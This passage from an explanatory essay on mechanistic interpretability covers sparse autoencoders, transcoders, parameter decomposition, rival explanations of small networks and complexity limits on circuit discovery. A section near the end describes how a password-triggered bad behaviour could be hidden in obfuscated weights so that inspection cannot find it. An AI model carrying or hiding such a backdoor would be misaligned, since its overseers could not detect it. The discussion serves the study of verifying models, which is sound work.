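The researchers reported that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about 15 working years. When transcoder features replaced every block of neurons in a smaller test model with 18 layers, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time.

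The transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. A model may spread one feature over several layers, so Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. This requires a set of output weights for each pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer, which comes to 351 sets for a model with 26 layers and 1,953 for one with 62. McDougall and colleagues say that the number of operations would also grow with the square of the number of layers, although skipping inactive features makes it roughly proportional to the number of layers. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For those models, cross-layer transcoders produced simpler graphs than ordinary transcoders did, with fewer features and connections.

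### Splitting the weights instead

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activity on a sample of text. In January 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition, which is meant to split up the network's weights instead.

Decomposition aims to write a network's weights as a sum of components, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, where each component is as simple as possible and only a few matter for any given input. In the running-maximum network, for example, the weights that connect neurons 2 and 4 might form one component. A version from later in 2025 makes every component a rank-one matrix, the simplest possible kind, which reads from one direction in the network's activity and writes to one other.

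This version also trains a helper network to estimate how important each component is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies every component at once by its own random number between its estimate and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A separate penalty keeps the estimates low. A component can therefore count as unimportant only if the network can lose any amount of it along with random amounts of the other unimportant components. This gives some protection against the problem in Avida, where removing instructions one at a time missed those that could stand in for each other.

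Because the components add up to the real weights, the decomposition doesn't leave activity unexplained the way an autoencoder does. Errors arise when removing supposedly unimportant components changes the output.

The method has had little testing on language models so far. The first papers used toy networks whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew. The largest model in the 2025 work was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, in which researchers located components for concepts such as golf and basketball. This is encouraging, but finding a few components is much easier than accounting for all of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model has over 200 times as many weights.

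### Using language models to do the reading

After the dictionary is trained, someone has to work out what each feature represents. At one minute per feature, the 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary would take about 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers therefore use language models to do most of the interpretation.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Superposition makes neurons hard to explain, and later work with autoencoder features has been more successful.

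McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test. They show a language model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to explain what activates the feature. They then give a model that explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and ask which passages activate the feature. Features that are active less often tend to score better. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

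Scores like these can be too generous. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it is active on every "stop" scores highly, because it covers every case where the feature is active and the score gives little weight to cases where it isn't. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Checking properly for false alarms with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method that explains features only as patterns of tokens.

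Another approach is to have a model describe internal activity directly, without a dictionary. In LatentQA, for example, researchers train a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's activity. A July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues also concerns representations that a model can put into words. These methods could save a lot of reading, but a fluent answer may be wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's main risks, and discuss how to validate what models report about themselves.

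### Full understanding or useful parts

People who look at these results disagree about whether to continue. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for much more work on interpretability. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that the field should get less money and attention, partly because of the size of the models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the essay argues, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary could still capture the main patterns, but it would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

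The rest of the essay's argument draws on the field's past results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Earlier methods for showing which parts of an image a network used gave almost the same pictures after researchers scrambled some of the network's layers. The essay recommends studying patterns across many neurons and using them to steer the model, without tracing the mechanism.

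The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation that a person could read, but weaker against explanations that only a computer uses or answers to narrow questions. The record so far is more worrying, though calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh, given that someone can now swap Texas for California inside a commercial model and get the answer that would be correct for California. The essay's author has also worked on the recommended alternative, which faces some of the same difficulties, since a pattern that usually accompanies dishonesty may also fail to indicate it in unusual cases.

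In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In one of their tests, autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues had reported a few case studies in which features could steer the model and probes mostly couldn't, but their probes were trained on only a handful of examples. Sparse autoencoders seem to be most useful to people who have few examples or don't know what they are looking for. Someone with a precise question and plenty of labelled data can usually get an answer with much less work.

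The work continued at a lower priority, and *Gemma Scope 2* came out nine months later. In it, McDougall and colleagues say they are interested in tracing large circuits and in applying autoencoders to practical problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), but are less excited about inventing new kinds of autoencoder.

Late in 2025, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind argued more broadly for what it called pragmatic interpretability. It said researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if it explains nothing about mechanisms. Leo Gao, the lead researcher on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks completely. He argued that understanding the mechanism is more likely to hold up in new situations than a tool that happens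 to do well on a test, and that research on networks trained to be sparse gives some reason for hope.

A partial dictionary can show that something is present in a model, but it can't on its own show that something is absent. If researchers find a feature for deception and the model lies more when they turn it up, that result holds even though other features are missing. But Templeton and colleagues hoped that suppressing the right features would one day give high assurance that a model won't help anyone build a chemical or biological weapon. That would require knowing that the model can't produce the same behaviour through the activity the dictionary fails to reproduce, which is a fifth or more of the total. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, is still an open problem.

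## How can a correct explanation be told from a plausible one?

Researchers who decompose a language model have no known correct answer to compare their results with. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by testing neuroscience methods on a computer chip whose design is completely known.

### A chip with a known design

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A separate team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulator that gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

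Electrical engineering students learn what a good explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds the numbers in two registers (small storage locations inside the chip). That unit is built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

The methods did not lead to anything like this. When Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, 1,565 of them made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped one or two games, so someone might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. In fact, these transistors do simple jobs, such as adding bits, which one game happens to need and another doesn't. The other methods had similar problems:

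| Method | Result | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five they show have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
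| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but explain little about how the chip carries out instructions |

Most of these results describe the data accurately and mislead only when someone treats them as an account of how the chip works. The test was also harsh, because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can usually arrange such a test for small networks but often can't for language models.

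Research on language models shows the same gap between finding a part and explaining it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses studies that located the layers where a model seems to store facts. Later work found that changing those layers did not reliably change the facts as expected. The layers did affect the model's answers, but nobody had worked out step by step how the model produced those answers.

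### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation can also cover every step while other explanations pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

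There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These are different algorithms that always give the same answer.

Researchers usually look for the algorithm in one of two ways, one of which is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by removing everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these layer by layer and listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

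The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to each gate. To test a match, researchers change the value of a gate in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and compare the two outputs. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to compute XOR and tried two of them by hand. Both passed the test perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

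The 85 circuits overlap, since they include the whole network and smaller circuits inside larger ones. Explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons also count as rivals, though this difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. On the other hand, the circuit search left out gates spread over several neurons, so it missed some interpretations, and the two algorithms that passed really are different.

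As the width of the two layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one match for an algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity either.

Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason a network has rival explanations. If so, networks with little spare capacity, like ARC's 432-weight one, may be hard to explain but have fewer rival explanations.

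Nobody can run this search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues' most realistic task was distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, and the last few layers of that network alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found related evidence about features in a language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in both runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features it really uses.

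### The dispute over shuffling

Different research teams have also proposed rival explanations. The best-documented case concerns networks that combine permutations, or shuffles, of five objects. There are 120 such shuffles, and the network is given two and must predict the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same set-up and trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The network can get the rest right only by learning the rule for combining shuffles.

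*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, explained these networks with matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each shuffle can be assigned one so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For addition on a circle, the matrices are rotations, so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

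The evidence looked strong. Scores calculated from just two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and using only those scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the parts the explanation relied on ruined the network's performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They thought the neurons instead tracked where objects end up.

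Suppose that five cards lie in positions 1 to 5. The first shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position p, and the second moves the card in position q to position 5. The two together move a card from 1 to 5 exactly when p = q. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers, one that depends only on p and one that depends only on q:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for p | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
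| Number added for q | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only if p and q are equal. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a positive output rules out a move from 1 to 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed catches the cases the first one misses. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and final positions identifies the shuffle. The shuffles that move 1 to 5 form a *coset*, so this became known as the coset explanation.

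The coset explanation surprisingly predicted that each neuron should become a better detector if it dropped the minus sign from negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also showed that the first team's matrix-based scores would fit the logits of a network that used cosets.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron has the properties both teams had reported, but that neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. The circuit can be described using five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which every shuffle moves onto one another. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This arrangement also explains why the networks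 learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. The less common kind needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Like Gross and colleagues, Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but nothing for about half. They found that many of the networks in that half lacked some of the pairs or broke the pattern in another way. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

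They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the results again favored that explanation. So an explanation can pass a series of well-designed interventions and still be wrong. A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either, since the mathematics used to turn it into a guarantee may have been too conservative.

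Research on this subject continues. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically which sets of matrices training selects and how it organises the structure within each set.

### Random networks and planted algorithms

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on both versions.

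A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model the researchers tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of both about equally well. When they gave every token a fresh random input, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance.

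A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to explain, and a random network can have one because its input already distinguishes "cat" from other words. So an explanation may be right about what the feature responds to without being evidence that training created it.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the two versions, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual scores worked better in some other settings. They separated random from trained networks in earlier work on one-layer models, and autoencoders trained on chess games found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

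Researchers can use random networks to test a method for false alarms. They can test whether it misses things by planting a known algorithm in a network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can compare a proposed explanation with the program. But compiled weights may look very different from trained ones.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to fix this by training networks to carry out a given circuit. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a circuit from research on language models. The paper also checks that training planted the circuits, because an earlier training method did not always do so. It reports that methods for finding circuits behaved similarly on these networks and on naturally trained ones.

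This makes the benchmark more useful, but a method that passes could still fail on an ordinary language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about results from Tracr. A planted algorithm also has a short description because a person wrote it, and nobody knows whether the algorithms networks learn in training have short descriptions too.

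### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Explanations at different levels can all be true of the same system. An engineer can correctly describe the 6502 as a machine that follows instructions or as a collection of logic gates. Clock and Pizza networks combine two numbers differently, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both with a single, more abstract algorithm. This doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, because they deliberately compared explanations at the same level, all in terms of logic gates.

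The researchers take more seriously the reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, both XOR algorithms correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the matching neurons, so someone who wanted to make those changes could use either.

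This reply is weaker for interpretations that researchers have only compared with a network's activity, because a label that fits the activity may give the wrong prediction when someone changes a neuron. The reply also depends on testing the explanations on the inputs that matter. XOR has only four possible inputs, and any two correct algorithms give the same output for each. But two explanations of a language model could make the same predictions for every passage in a test set and different predictions for a prompt that nobody tried.

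*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes a formal test of usefulness, partly in response to the microprocessor study. Someone who has reverse-engineered a system should be able to name a smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some other desired way. They must work from a short summary and a few experiments on the system, too few to succeed by trial and error. No procedure can pass this test for every system, but people can pass it for some simple ones. The Donkey Kong transistors would be little help, because knowing which parts stop a game isn't enough to work out how to change it.

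Others want an explanation to match the network's own steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the network's.

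This is stricter than the tests in the XOR study, which ignored every neuron outside the circuit and required only that a neuron's activity could be divided into zeros and ones. It would probably rule out many of the rival explanations. But the network's own weights would pass perfectly, so faithfulness can't be the only criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. They accept that this will work only if networks learn algorithms that people can understand, and they call that assumption a conjecture.

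*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists explanatory virtues and uses them to compare methods. Such a list can rank two explanations that pass the same tests, but it doesn't determine how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter explanation. That depends on how someone wants to use the explanation.

### What checking adds to the bill

Some checks take very little computation. Stander and colleagues made nine kinds of change to their networks, and testing each one on every pair of shuffles takes nine passes through all the pairs, or about 130,000 runs per network. By comparison, the most important set of matrices in the first team's main network appeared only after about 50,000 passes through the training data.

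A proof can take less computation than the test it replaces. Wu and colleagues' proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running a network on every pair took 2.20 seconds. The advantage should grow with the number of shuffles, so it could be about six times as large for six objects, which have 720 shuffles. These times don't include the work of finding the explanation.

Controls for sparse autoencoders can take as much computation as the original decomposition. For the two smaller Gemma 2 models, repeating the decomposition once on random weights and once from a different starting point would raise the total from about a seventh of the training computation to about three sevenths. But a smaller control may be enough. Heap and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on 100 million tokens, an eightieth of what a standard Gemma Scope dictionary used, and got similar results when they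 used a billion.

Ruling out rivals takes far more work. Testing the 6502's transistors one at a time on three games takes 10,530 simulated start-ups, while testing every pair takes about 18 million. Méloux and colleagues had to abandon their search for every circuit in their larger networks, though no network in that experiment had more than ten hidden neurons. Even finding the smallest circuit in a network can be computationally hard. In practice, researchers can test an explanation against the rivals somebody has thought of. In the shuffling dispute, that required a second team to repeat the first team's work and a third to explain why the two disagreed.

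## What do hardness proofs rule out?

Ruling out rival explanations would be easier if a computer could reliably find the smallest circuit behind any behaviour of a network. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed for such a task grows with the size of the problem. Its proofs apply to every possible method, including methods not yet invented. But each proof concerns one precisely stated problem, and explaining a network doesn't always require solving that problem.

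### Searching for a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed many such problems in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A basic one is to find a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input, or to report that there isn't one. Any set of neurons counts as a circuit here. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Language models contain blocks of this kind.

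The obvious method is to test every subset of the neurons. Three neurons have eight subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. A computer that tests a million subsets per second would need about a second for twenty neurons, 13 days for forty and about 37,000 years for sixty.

Each extra neuron doubles the work. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³ for n neurons. An n³ method would take 216,000 steps for sixty neurons, and doubling the number of neurons would multiply its work by only eight.

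A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy. There are 100 million ways to link ten towns with nine cables, but repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that doesn't close a loop always finds the cheapest way without comparing them all. So it takes a proof to show that finding small circuits has no similar shortcut.

The usual proof shows that a problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems that have resisted decades of effort. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. (An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.)

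### Friends at a party

It is NP-hard to decide whether a party includes k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any list of guests and who they know into a neural network, so that finding a small circuit in the network means finding such a group.

Suppose k is 4. Each guest becomes a neuron that outputs 1. Each pair of guests who know each other becomes a neuron that adds the outputs of their two neurons and subtracts 1. This pair neuron outputs 1 if both guests are in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The final neuron outputs 1 only if at least six pair neurons do, because four people who all know one another form six pairs.

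Suppose the limit is 12 neurons. The input and output neurons use two and the six pairs use six, which leaves four for guests. A circuit of this size can output 1 only if its six pairs involve just four guests, who must then all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits in any network would therefore also be a fast way to find groups of guests who all know one another at any party.

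This network has only four layers, one input and one output, and all its weights are 0 or 1. Keeping networks shallow or their weights simple therefore doesn't make the problem easy.

Some hard problems become manageable when one number in them is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the party problem with another NP-complete problem, placing k guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard on at least one end. A known method solves this in about 2ᵏ steps for each element of the map, so ten guards take about 1,024 steps per element, however large the map is. Problems like this are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. The party problem almost certainly isn't, and trying every group of ten among 1,000 guests would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

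Like the party problem, circuit search stays hard even when the circuit is small and the network is shallow, with few inputs and outputs and only small weights.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit with at most five neurons more than the smallest. We could join six copies of a network into one and run the method on that. With at most five extra neurons across six copies, the circuit it found in at least one copy would have to be the smallest possible. The same argument works for any fixed number of extra neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, and fast methods that are right with high probability. Their proof for this problem doesn't rule out a fast method whose circuits are always at most, say, twice as large as necessary.

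### Which questions are hard

The table below gives the main results. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists. "Hard" means that none exists unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. "Harder" means that the problem would probably stay hard even with an instant solver for NP-complete problems.

| Question about a network | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
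| Which small circuit gives the same output? | Hard | Harder |
| Which few neurons change the output if someone removes them? | Hard | Hard |
| Which few neurons change the output if someone fixes their values? | Hard | Hard |
| Which few neurons carry over another input's output if someone copies in their activity from it? | Hard | Hard |
| Which few neurons overlap with every circuit that gives the right output? | Hard | Hard |
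| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | Hard | Hard |
| Which circuit gives the same output and has at least one neuron known to be essential? | Fast | Open |

Counting the circuits that give the right output is also hard, so we can't expect to count them in an arbitrary large network the way Méloux and colleagues did in their small ones. But it is fast to find neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another, because this only requires running the network on both sets and comparing the results.

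The question about removing neurons from a chosen group is fixed-parameter tractable for a single input. If someone suspects that some neurons in a group of 20 back one another up, testing every subset takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is.

In the top row, covering every input instead of just one makes the problem harder because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. Checking it on one input takes a single run. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, far too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often turn out not to be.

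### One essential neuron

The fast entry in the bottom row of the table is for *quasi-minimal* circuits. A search for one starts by listing the neurons in any order, which is the order they will be removed in. The full network gives the right output, and the network with every neuron removed doesn't. The search tests the version halfway between. If that version gives the right output, the search continues among versions with more neurons removed, and otherwise among those with fewer. Repeated halving leads to two versions that differ by a single neuron, and only the larger gives the right output. The larger version is the circuit, and removing that neuron would break it.

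The method takes about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million. But the other neurons in the circuit may be useless. If the first neuron in the order is essential, the method can return the whole network. A sensible order makes a smaller circuit more likely, and the researchers suggest using gradients to choose the order.

### Questions about inputs

Barceló and colleagues studied questions about a model's inputs instead of its internal parts. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant without debts, and approves those with debts only if they have both a job and a guarantor. It approves Anna, who has debts, a job and a guarantor. Changing just one fact, such as her having a job, would reverse the decision. Two facts, her job and her guarantor, are a sufficient reason for approval, because with both she would be approved whether or not she had debts. Overall, the model approves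 five of the eight possible combinations of the three facts.

These answers are easy to see with three facts, but for larger models the difficulty depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder |
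| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many combinations get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

People usually consider decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests, among the easiest models to understand, yet one of these questions is NP-complete for them. This kind of hardness is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand a model.

The bottom row is about estimation. The share of inputs that get a yes is an average, so sampling can estimate it. For a single neuron, a fast method can get within any chosen percentage of the exact number of these inputs. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for every multilayer network.

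Sampling can estimate an average to within, say, one percentage point, and the proof doesn't conflict with that. Estimating the average to within 1% of its true value is harder, because it requires distinguishing a network that never outputs yes from one that outputs yes on a single input out of 2¹⁰⁰. So the proof is a serious obstacle to a general method for estimating very rare failures, but not to measuring ordinary error rates.

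If a further assumption holds and the precision of the weights is limited, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

A small change in the question can make it much easier. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied sets of facts that make a decision likely instead of certain. The model approves Anna, but the chance of approval is 62.5% if we know nothing about her and only 25% if all we know is that she has debts. Because an extra fact can make an explanation of one decision worse, finding a set with no unnecessary facts may require testing many combinations.

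Averaged over all applicants, matching on more facts never makes two applicants less likely to get the same decision. Two randomly chosen applicants get the same decision 53% of the time, and two who match on debts get the same decision 81% of the time. We can therefore start with all the facts and try dropping each in turn, as long as the average stays above a chosen threshold. When no single fact can be dropped, no group of facts can be dropped either. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding this kind of explanation takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if the average is over a fixed dataset. Finding one for a single decision is still NP-hard. But the explanation describes only the model's behavior on that dataset, and doesn't show what happens inside the model.

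### When no procedure works at all

A problem is *undecidable* if no procedure solves every case, however long it runs. Gurushankar and Grover proved that their test of reverse-engineering is undecidable. The test is to find the smallest set of changes that would make a system behave in a desired way.

If the system already has the required behaviour, the correct answer is that it needs no changes. A procedure that always passed the test could therefore tell whether any given system has any given behaviour. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can do this for all computer programs. For example, a program might run another program to the end and then add two numbers. It does addition only if the other program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop.

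Gurushankar and Grover's proof applies even if the summary of the system can be any length, but it doesn't allow experiments on the system. It also assumes that each part of the system can hold infinitely many values, such as any fraction. The digits of one fraction can then store unlimited data, which lets the system imitate any program.

A trained network on a real computer doesn't satisfy this assumption. Gurushankar and Grover prove that their systems, when limited to a finite set of values, are only finite automata, machines with a fixed number of possible states. If each of the 16 neurons in ARC's 432-weight network stores 32 bits, the network has at most 2⁵¹² internal states. A procedure could in principle go through them all, so Rice's theorem no longer applies. But 2⁵¹² is about 10¹⁵⁴, too many to check in practice, so the remaining question is how much work a better method would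 take.

### Scrambled programs

Cryptography provides an argument that does apply to finite networks. *Program obfuscation* rewrites code so that it still works but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Ideally, someone with the rewritten code would learn nothing that they couldn't learn by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program.

A weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is enough to obstruct reverse-engineering. It guarantees that if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. In 2020, researchers showed how to build it from assumptions that many cryptographers consider well founded.

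Suppose one program always behaves well, while another behaves badly if its input contains a secret password. The second program can store only a scrambled version of the password, as websites do, and check whether the input scrambles to the same value. With a suitable scrambling function, obfuscation can make the two programs impossible to tell apart efficiently. Testing won't find the password either, because a 128-bit password has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

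Any such program can become a neural network. Barceló and colleagues proved that any circuit of logic gates can be translated in polynomial time into a multilayer network that imitates it. An efficient method that fully explained every finished network would therefore expose the difference between the two programs. If the cryptographic assumptions are right, no such method exists.

Training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated program by accident, because obfuscation is an elaborate construction that makes programs enormously larger, and there is no obvious reason why selecting for good scores would lead to it. The hardness argument based on obfuscation matters more when someone supplies only the finished weights and may have hidden something in them. It doesn't cover methods that follow a network throughout training, before anyone could have scrambled it.

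### Do trained networks contain the hard cases?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Researchers built the party network by hand from a guest list, whereas training produces networks that do well on data. NP-hardness means only that no fast method works on every network, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to analyze.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence is against it. They point to experiments in which automated methods found circuits that were unfaithful, larger than necessary, or very different depending on the task and settings. One popular method goes through a network's components one at a time, removing each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't find a minimal circuit within a given size limit in every network.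 They argue that it is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain both its successes and its failures.

This is a plausible account of how the method goes wrong, but weak evidence that trained networks are hard cases. A method that removes one part at a time can return an oversized circuit even when a different method would quickly find the smallest one. Better evidence would come from measuring how the work of finding the smallest circuit grows with the size of the trained network. The researchers recommend looking for structure in trained weights that separates easy cases from hard ones.

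Some NP-hard problems are routinely handled in practice, which is a reason for caution about their conclusion. Computer scientists proved around 1990 that training a network of three neurons to fit a set of examples is NP-complete, yet gradient descent trains networks with billions of weights. It succeeds partly because people accept weights that work well, even if they aren't the best possible. Chip designers also routinely use programs that solve very large logic puzzles of an NP-complete type. These programs might work on the circuit problem for a single input, because it can be translated into the same type of puzzle. The problem can't be translated this way when the circuit must match the network on every input.

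Redundancy could also help in practice, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if many circuits produce the same behaviour. But Adolfi and colleagues note that redundancy brings back the problem of rival explanations.

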